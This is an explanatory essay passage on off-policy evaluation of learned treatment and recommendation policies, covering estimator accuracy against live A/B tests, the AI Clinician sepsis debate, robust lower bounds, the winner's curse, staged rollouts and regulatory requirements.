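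Each action is a ranked list of products, so the number of possible actions is huge and some importance weights are extremely large. Capping the weights reduces variance but introduces bias. In one test, the cap had to be below about 100 for the variance to be low enough to detect a 1% improvement, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

Gilotte and colleagues capped the weights at 100 and tried to correct the resulting bias. One correction, dividing by the sum of the capped weights, assumes that the reward lost to the cap is similar to the reward that remains, which can be badly wrong. In their example, 10% of customers are registered, and a new policy raises their average reward from 10 to 12, while the average for other customers stays at 1. The average across all customers therefore rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the cap removes 30% of the registered customers' weight, so the estimate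 is 1.8, which makes the new policy look worse than the old one. Their best estimator avoids this error by making a separate correction for each context.

| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Precision | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| One overall correction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| A correction for each group of contexts | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
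| A correction for each context | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The paper doesn't define precision, which could mean either the share of predicted improvements that were real or the share of all decisions that were right. Either way, the best estimator was right only a little over half the time.

The uncorrected estimate tends to be too low because capping can only remove reward. Thomas and colleagues rely on the same property for their high-confidence bound. At Criteo, it made the estimator so cautious that it missed most of the real improvements. Gilotte and colleagues consider a missed improvement worse than a false alarm, since testing a bad policy wastes only one A/B test, while the benefit of a good policy that is never tested is lost for good. A hospital would probably consider the false alarm worse.

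The conditions also favoured the offline estimates. Both sets of records came from the same A/B test, so they covered the same weeks and the same mix of users. The correlation of 0.49 therefore reflects how ordinary OPE performed when the environment barely changed.

### One week at ZOZOTOWN

Anyone can repeat this kind of check with the data Saito and colleagues published, but for only two policies. In three campaigns over seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each visit to either the learning algorithm or the random policy. Saito and colleagues used the learning algorithm's log to estimate the random policy's click rate, then compared the estimate with the actual rate.

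The table shows the typical error of the most accurate of seven estimators, next to the true gap between the two policies. All figures are clicks per 1,000 recommendations:

| Campaign | True gap | Smallest error, 10,000 records | Smallest error, 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Men's | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Women's | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

With 300,000 records, the best estimates were accurate enough to tell the policies apart, but with 10,000, the error in two campaigns was larger than the difference to be detected. An analyst would probably do worse, because the table shows results for the estimator that turned out to be most accurate, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance. In the men's and women's campaigns, plain regression was best with 10,000 records, and a doubly robust method that shrinks large weights was best with 300,000. Saito and colleagues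 conclude that the field needs a reliable way to choose an estimator from the data alone.

### Errors in the live result

An offline estimate can disagree with a live test because of error in the live test. If half the variance in Criteo's 39 live results were noise, even perfect predictions of the true effects would have a correlation of only 0.71 with those results.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares estimators for choosing k people to receive a treatment, against reference values from randomised trials. When the reference shared its records with the estimates, a weighting or doubly robust method was best on all three data sets. When the reference came from separate records, the direct method was best on all three, and every estimator's error rose by 48% to 114%. These increases were several times the size of the differences between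 estimators, so the paper concludes that such comparisons can't reliably rank them.

An ordinary A/B test can also lead a clinic to choose the wrong policy more often than necessary. Suppose the clinic runs a live test of "A for everyone" against the tailored policy, with 500 patients on each. The true values are 0.70 and 0.74, and the standard error of the difference is 0.028, so the worse policy scores higher about 8% of the time. But both policies give A to group 1, so any difference between their group 1 results is due to chance. If the clinic compares only the group 2 patients and multiplies the difference by their share of the population, the standard error falls to 0.014, and the worse policy scores higher about 0.2% of the time.

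*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses this kind of overlap to make live tests more efficient, while still treating them as the gold standard. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) compares two algorithms through a hypothetical third that lies between them, and reports fewer wrong choices than the usual A/B averages or standard offline methods produce. Both papers treat offline evaluation as a way to improve live tests as well as a substitute for them.

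### Which policies get a live test

Companies often use offline estimates to decide which policies to test, and this distorts later comparisons. Suppose the true improvements of a company's new policies vary around zero with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and so do the errors of its offline estimates. Among policies with an estimated improvement of two points, the true improvement will average only one point. The live results will look disappointing even if the estimator is unbiased and nothing in the environment has changed. The company also won't discover how many good policies it rejected.

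Facebook's Horizon platform automatically runs several estimators on the logs, and the results determine which policies are worth an online test, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. One policy decided whether to send users a notification, and its first version was trained entirely on the old system's logs. Its A/B test results were neutral at first and improved as it retrained on data from its own decisions. The survey doesn't give the offline estimate, so we can't tell how wrong it was.

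A field trial in maternal health also had no policy with both an offline estimate and a live result. *Learning to Call* (2025) tested a policy that chose when to phone people with health messages. They answered 46.3% of its calls, compared with 44.8% of calls at random times. The paper used the random calls to evaluate a simpler policy offline and estimated that people would answer only 43.6% of its calls, but that policy never ran. According to the paper, a bootstrap supported the difference between this estimate and the rate for random calls. However, a rough calculation from the 25,109 logged calls puts the standard error at about one percentage point, nearly as large as the difference.

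### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2018) presented the best-known learned treatment policy. Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but the best doses are uncertain. The AI Clinician chooses one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. It sorts patients into 750 states by their measurements and history, and its reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

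Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from one database of intensive care records and evaluated it on another. They used self-normalised importance weights and the bootstrap, and reported that the policy's value was reliably higher than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of this kind of evaluation in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) and *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). One weakness is that few patients receive the recommended treatment throughout. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions. If doctors had an 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each decision, only 1.8% of patients would be treated as it recommends every time, so even a large database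 contains far less evidence about the policy than its size suggests.

Another is confounding, which also undermines the finding about matching doses. Suppose 80% of patients are mildly ill, get a low dose and have a 5% death rate, while the other 20% are severely ill, get a high dose and have a 40% death rate. Suppose also that the dose makes no difference. A policy of "low dose for everyone" matches the doses of only the mildly ill, so the death rate is 5% among patients whose dose matches the policy and 40% among the rest. This gap makes the policy look excellent, but adopting it would leave the overall death rate unchanged at 12%.

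The guidelines also warn about simplistic rewards. A policy rewarded for reaching a blood pressure target might give too much vasopressor and cause harm later. The AI Clinician's reward, survival, is much better, but it still leaves out disability and other harms to survivors.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined what the AI Clinician's policy would do for individual patients and challenged the original paper's claims. A policy's average value can hide recommendations that any doctor would refuse to follow.

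Komorowski and colleagues published further details of their method in 2019. Komorowski, Faisal and Celi had also co-written the guidelines, so they evidently shared many of the concerns. Three of the original team later worked with Festor, Jia and others on a follow-up study. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and checked how often the policy's recommendations ran into them. The policy did so less often than the doctors for three hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. The team then changed the reward to discourage hazardous decisions and retrained the policy. This addresses some of the worries about individual recommendations, but it compares decisions with experts' views of safety, not with the outcomes of patients treated under the policy.

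No published trial appears to have measured how patients fare under the AI Clinician, so the accuracy of its offline estimate is still unknown.

### Other treatment policies

Most of the more recent sepsis policies also have only offline estimates. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023) used a Dutch database to learn when to give steroids, and found lower estimated mortality under the learned policy than under the doctors' own. It tested the policy on a random part of the same database, and calls for external validation before any bedside trial. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) says that learned sepsis policies still face "a severe evaluation challenge". It proposes a richer reward and a new off-policy estimator, but the estimator can't replace a live comparison.

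In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to start vasopressin and tested it on records from many other American hospitals. Patients whose treatment followed the rule had lower mortality. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one hospital, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because doctors in different hospitals may respond to the same unrecorded signs.

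The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true and recommends treating most outputs as hypotheses. Another review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, notes a lack of prospective studies showing outcomes, meaning studies that follow patients from the time the system comes into use.

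Learned policies for insulin dosing have got further in live testing, perhaps because blood sugar responds within hours and doctors can correct a mistake. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave a learned policy's doses to 16 hospital patients. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, without severe hypoglycaemia. However, the trial had no control group, and patients in hospital for diabetes often improve under ordinary care. The trial showed that the policy could be used under supervision, but not whether it was better than a doctor or whether an offline estimate of its value was correct.

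### Which errors a robust bound would have covered

A robust bound would have solved only some of these problems. ZOZOTOWN's large errors with small logs came from sampling, so an ordinary confidence bound would have been enough. Criteo's capped estimates were usually too low, which leaves a lower bound valid but less useful.

Fitted Q-evaluation's tendency to overestimate poor policies is harder to deal with. The robust estimators for sequences also rely on a fitted value function, so they can have the same problem.

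A bound that allows for hidden confounding addresses the right problem for the AI Clinician, but it would probably be too low to support any policy, because even mild confounding compounds over 18 decisions. The shortage of patients whose treatment matched the policy would lower a valid bound further. The self-normalised weights that Komorowski and colleagues used lack this safeguard and can give a high estimate from a handful of survivors. A robust bound also couldn't detect a flawed reward.

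The Criteo and ZOZOTOWN comparisons can't show whether a robust bound would have held if the environment had changed, because the logs and the live results came from the same weeks.

No published study appears to have tested a robust bound against a live deployment. The Michigan study came fairly close, but it estimated how policies would perform in each held-out city by reweighting an old experiment. The replication projects compared real results from different sites, but they tested prediction intervals for the effects of fixed treatments, not lower bounds on the performance of learned policies.

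A company with an archive of A/B tests could do the missing study without running new ones. For each test, it would compute a robust bound from logs several months older than the test, using a radius fixed in advance, and check whether the live value fell below the bound. Even if the bound held in all of 39 independent tests, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the bound fails less than about 7% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 tests without a failure. The company would also have to report how many good policies the bound would have approved, since a bound of zero clicks would pass every test.

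## From a guaranteed value to a decision to deploy

If all five premises of the argument for deployment hold, the candidate earns at least v once it is in use. The clinic may still have reason not to switch, because the coin might earn more in the same environment, and a higher average can leave some patients worse off. The clinic also has to decide how fast to switch and what would make it switch back.

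### Both policies in the same environment

Deploying the candidate only when v is higher than the incumbent's present value can reject a better policy, because the shift that lowers the candidate's value may also lower the incumbent's. If a new strain could lower recovery by up to 12 percentage points under both treatments, the candidate's robust value would be 0.58, and it would fail this test while still leading the coin by 0.10.

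A policy can pass the same test and still do worse than the one it replaces. Suppose the clinic had been giving B to everyone, with a value of 0.50, and group 2 could grow to 80% of patients. The candidate's robust value is 0.55, so it passes. But if group 2 did grow to 80%, giving B to everyone would have a value of 0.65.

The clinic needs the worst-case difference, which judges both policies in the same environment before looking for the worst one:

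D(π, π₀) = inf over P in U of [V_P(π) − V_P(π₀)],

where π₀ is the incumbent and U is the uncertainty set. It is +0.10 in the first example and −0.10 in the second.

When only the mix of groups can change, the worst-case difference is easy to calculate because the coin's value stays at 0.60. If group 2 can grow to 40% of patients, the candidate's robust value is 0.65, so the worst-case difference is 0.05.

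Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use this difference for sequences of decisions. They criticise the usual test, which requires the candidate's worst value to reach the incumbent's best. A policy can fail this test against itself. With the new strain, for example, the coin's value ranges from 0.48 to 0.60, so its worst value is below its best. Jagerman and colleagues apply a rule of this form to sampling error.

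Petrik and colleagues also show that randomising can help. Suppose there are two possible environments, and one change to the incumbent gains 1 point in the first and nothing in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by coin flip gains half a point on average in both environments.

Computing the worst-case difference over a sequence is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, because the same transition probabilities have to be bad for the candidate and good for the incumbent. The problem becomes easy if the incumbent's transitions are known exactly, since its value is then constant. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this, partly because the incumbent usually produced the data. The assumption is reasonable when estimation error is the only concern, but if the environment changes, the incumbent's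 future performance can no longer be predicted from past data.

### What the log can't show about the difference

When outcomes can change too, the worst-case difference depends, like the break-even size of a joint KL set, on how each patient would have fared under both treatments. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people who would do well under one treatment and badly under another. For patients who would recover on B but not on A, the limits are

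lowest share = E[max(μ_B − μ_A, 0)], highest share = E[min(μ_B, 1 − μ_A)],

where μ_A and μ_B are the success rates in each group. In the clinic the share is between 4% and 30%. Those patients are the ones an unfavourable environment would make more common.

The worst-case difference over a joint KL set of radius 0.05 is +0.02 if the share is 4% and −0.04 if it is 30%, so even a perfect experiment couldn't determine whether the candidate passes. The naive comparison would give −0.05 because the candidate's robust value is 0.55.

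Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, find the same dependence with Wasserstein sets. They measure a policy's gain over treating nobody, and let both outcomes and personal characteristics shift. In the worst environment, people who benefit from treatment move just across the policy's boundary into the untreated region, and people harmed by treatment move the other way. The more individual effects vary among people with identical records, the more these moves can reduce the policy's gain. They therefore give bounds on the robust value. The upper bound applies if the people who do best untreated also do best when treated, and the lower bound applies if those people do worst when treated.

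In their sets, however, the naive comparison is exact. The worst-case gain of any policy that treats someone equals its robust value minus the present average outcome of untreated people, because the policy's value can fall to its worst case without any change in untreated outcomes. The new strain was different because it had to affect A and B equally. Before using the naive comparison, an analyst should therefore check whether the changes in the set would also affect the incumbent. Adjaho and Christensen's main results are for outcomes with no upper or lower limit, so they don't carry over directly to recovery rates.

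The radius is the largest possible change in the average treatment effect. In data on a business training programme in Kenya, the profits of untrained firms drifted by about 13 shillings a year. That drift suggests a radius of about 50 for a decision four years after the experiment, roughly a third of the training's effect of 157.

Under hidden confounding, a new policy should also be compared with the incumbent. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) looks for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over the current standard of care. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* shows that, for one-step decisions, this policy keeps the incumbent's choice wherever the treatment effect could be either positive or negative. At Λ = 2, A is at least 0.04 better than B in group 1, but in group 2 A could be anywhere from 0.40 worse to 0.08 better. The clinic would therefore give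 A to group 1 and keep tossing the coin for group 2.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose the clinic scores 20 rules on the same log. Every rule has a true value of 0.60, and the estimates have independent errors and a standard error of 0.03 each. The highest estimate will average about 0.656, and its ordinary 95% lower bound will average 0.607. There is a 64% chance that at least one rule's lower bound exceeds the true value of 0.60. Estimates from one log usually share some of their errors, which makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it.

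Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and using robust values doesn't prevent it. If 20 rules had the same robust value at δ = 0.02 and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would be too high by about 0.04 on average.

The simplest remedy is for the clinic to choose a rule on half of the log and compute the bound on the other half. This makes the estimate right on average but raises its standard error to 0.042. Alternatively, the clinic can use all the records and divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 rules. The chosen rule's lower bound then averages 0.572, and the guarantee holds however the errors in the 20 estimates are related.

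Other methods correct for the selection. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the choice of winner and report shorter intervals than existing methods. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting, which chooses a winner on one part of the data, evaluates it on the rest, and then rotates the parts, had the least bias when the options were nearly equal. No correction was needed when the options differed greatly. They warn that removing bias tends to add variance, so a corrected estimate may no longer show that a good challenger beats the incumbent.

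A company can also design the policy with the test in mind. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trade expected improvement against the chance of passing a later significance test on held-out data. The policy most likely to pass makes small changes to the incumbent, with good evidence that they are improvements. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) reports that ranking policies by either estimated mean or lower bound can be suboptimal, depending on what the user needs the ranking for.

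### A dispute over refugee placement

Splitting the data doesn't help if the evaluation relies on a biased model. Suppose A and B work equally well for patients over 80, but a model that fits a straight line to age overestimates the value of A for them by 0.15. Lines fitted to either half of the log will have about the same error. A policy learned from the first half will give A to patients over 80, and the model fitted to the second half will predict a gain for them when the true gain is zero.

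In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue that this problem is widespread. Of 55 papers they sampled from *Management Science*, 53 evaluated policies with predictive models alone. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one, but model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

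The original refugee-matching team replied with real American data. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluated their assignments with methods that use recorded outcomes, relying on past placements that had been close to random. The table gives estimated employment gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals, for the versions that keep small locations separate and use known placement frequencies:

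| Data | Model alone | Doubly robust | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| All of 2016 | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. Their estimates are similar in size, and most of the intervals across all their versions exclude zero, but the intervals are wide. The doubly robust interval for the original study includes true gains of both 2 and 20 points, so much of the model's 13.2-point estimate could still be bias. The simulation shows that the old method can produce a large estimated gain when there is none, and the reply makes it less likely that this happened in the original study.

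### A good average that hides harm

"A for everyone" raises the clinic's overall success rate from 0.60 to 0.70 but lowers group 2's from 0.60 to 0.50. Among 1,000 patients, 120 more recover in group 1 and 20 fewer in group 2. Someone who sees only the overall value of 0.70 can't tell that group 2 does worse.

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, let the user forbid such results. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed them in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). The user writes each forbidden behaviour as a function g that is positive when the behaviour occurs, and sets an error probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

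Pr( g(chosen policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm uses one part of the data to pick a promising policy and the rest to test whether that policy meets the constraints, much like the procedure for high-confidence policy improvement. If no policy passes, it returns "no solution found".

Suppose the clinic requires, with 95% confidence overall, that neither group does worse than on the coin. "A for everyone" fails. The tailored policy, A for group 1 and B for group 2, passes if the clinic tests it on 1,000 new records, because the lower bound on group 2's improvement is about +0.03. With only 200 records, that bound is −0.05 and the tailored policy fails too, but giving A to group 1 and keeping the coin for group 2 would still pass.

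Constraints like these protect only the groups that someone has specified, and each extra constraint requires more data. They also can't rule out harm to individuals. The coin already gives A to half the patients, so by Kallus's limits, switching to "A for everyone" would make between 2% and 15% of patients miss a recovery they would otherwise have had. For the tailored policy, the range is 0% to 13%. Recording more about each patient narrows these ranges but reduces them to a single value only in extreme cases. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, so a clinic worried about change needs a worst case for each group as well as for the average.

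### Vetting offline or testing live

People who favour offline vetting worry about the harm a bad policy can do once it is live. Theocharous and colleagues, who built recommendation systems at Adobe, want a guaranteed lower bound on a policy's performance before any costly A/B test, and say that a company should never deploy a policy worse than the one it replaces. Jagerman and colleagues object that systems which experiment on users give those users poor results while learning. Trials are also limited to the conditions in which they run. Adjaho and Christensen note that experiments often use unrepresentative groups or artificial conditions, and that years may pass before anyone acts on the results. A trial this spring can't show what resistance will do next winter, but a robust calculation can at least allow for it.

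Advocates of randomised trials reply that the offline lower bound is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold, so they consider it a poor substitute for observing what happens to patients. Randomisation makes it unnecessary to know why doctors chose the treatments they did. A live test also includes what happens between a recommendation and a treatment, such as overrides and shortages, and it can expose problems that the analyst did not think to include in the uncertainty set.

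Each side is right about some of the premises. A trial can secure the premises about the reasons behind past decisions and about overlap, and it can record later outcomes such as relapse. It can't show that next year's environment will resemble this year's, so the clinic should compute worst cases from trial data too. But robust bounds haven't been checked against live results enough to justify using them in place of a trial. Where a trial is possible and its harms are reversible, offline evaluation is best used to decide which policies to test in one.

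### Releasing a policy in stages

After offline vetting, the clinic can run the candidate silently, computing its recommendations for real patients without acting on them. This reveals faulty inputs and new kinds of patient, and shows how often doctors would have chosen differently. If the coin is still assigning treatments, the new records also give an up-to-date estimate of the candidate's value. A silent run can't show how patients or staff will react once the clinic acts on the recommendations.

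The clinic next runs a small randomised rollout in which some patients are still treated according to the coin. It needs this comparison group for as long as it monitors the candidate. If it tracked only the candidate's success rate and the partly resistant infection arrived, a good sequential test would raise an alarm after roughly 100 patients. Withdrawing the candidate would then be a mistake, because the coin would be doing even worse.

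The clinic will want to look at the results often, and an ordinary test doesn't allow for that. Ten evenly spaced looks with a 5% test raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. A test that stays valid at every look can work like this, separately for each group:

1. Pair each patient on the candidate with a patient on the coin from the same group.
2. Ignore pairs in which both recover or neither does.
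3. Start a counter at 1. Multiply it by 1.2 if only the coin's patient recovers, and by 0.8 if only the candidate's patient does.
4. Withdraw the candidate from that group if the counter ever reaches 20.

If the candidate is at least as good as the coin, the counter doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the clinic checks. A second counter with the factors swapped tests for benefit in the same way.

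These tests can be slow to detect harm. If the success rates are as they were in the log, it will take about 140 pairs to detect the benefit in group 1 and about 300 to detect the harm in group 2. Because group 2 is only a fifth of patients, the clinic would need about 350 arrivals to detect the benefit and 3,000 to detect the harm. A clinic that expanded the rollout as soon as it saw a benefit overall, and withdrew the candidate only on proof of harm, would expose most of group 2 to the worse policy for a long time. It would do better to expand only in groups where it has evidence of benefit.

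The rule for withdrawing the policy, and who has the authority to apply it, should be decided before the rollout begins. The incumbent must also remain ready to use. Some effects outlast the policy, though. If heavy use of A causes resistance, going back to the coin won't make A effective again.

### Altered records

All of this assumes that nobody has falsified the records. Someone who stands to gain from a policy's approval might change the log, a form of data poisoning. In the clinic's log, each falsely recorded recovery on A adds 0.001 to the candidate's estimated lead, so inventing the whole lead of 0.10 would take 100 false entries. In the log where only 1% of group 2 received A, a single false entry for one of those patients adds 0.1, so an attacker would target the records with the largest weights.

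An ordinary uncertainty set offers little protection against false records, because it is centred on the log. If the clinic believes that at most m of its n records could be false, it can subtract m × (largest weight)/n from its lower bound on the candidate's value. With 20 false records and a largest weight of 2, the bound falls from 0.65 to 0.61. Storing propensities at the moment of decision in a form that nobody can edit later also helps, as does checking the most heavily weighted records against the original patient files.

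### What regulators require

Rules in the United States and the European Union call for evidence before release and monitoring afterwards, but neither set of rules prescribes robust off-policy evaluation or a size for the uncertainty set.

A company that sells AI-based medical software in the United States can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. A company could use its plan to replace one learned policy with another only if the plan covered that kind of replacement.

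The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, protect them from attacks such as data poisoning, and monitor them in use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The later date would probably apply to software that chooses treatments.

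### Stating the claim

Wibowo and colleagues recommend that any claim of robustness specify which components changed, when, and how. For a decision to deploy, it should also state the size of the set, the break-even size and what the analysis left out. The clinic's claim for "A for everyone" might read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A for everyone against the coin in the same environment, by recovery at four weeks, from 1,000 coin-assigned records |
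| Changes covered | The mix of the two groups, and an equal fall in A's success rate in both |
| Size | Group 2 at most 35% of patients, and a fall of at most 5 points |
| Guarantee | A lead of at least 0.01, with 95% confidence |
| Break-even size | Group 2 at 60%, or a fall of 20 points, or 40% and 10 points together. With an allowance for sampling error, 48% alone or 15 points alone |
| Known harm | Success in group 2 falls from 0.60 to 0.50 |
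| Not covered | New kinds of patient, changes in how well B works, doctors' overrides, resistance caused by wider use of A, relapse after four weeks, unrecorded overrides of the coin, altered records |

A manager who reads this can see that the nursing home, which would bring group 2 to 50% of patients, lies outside the guarantee.
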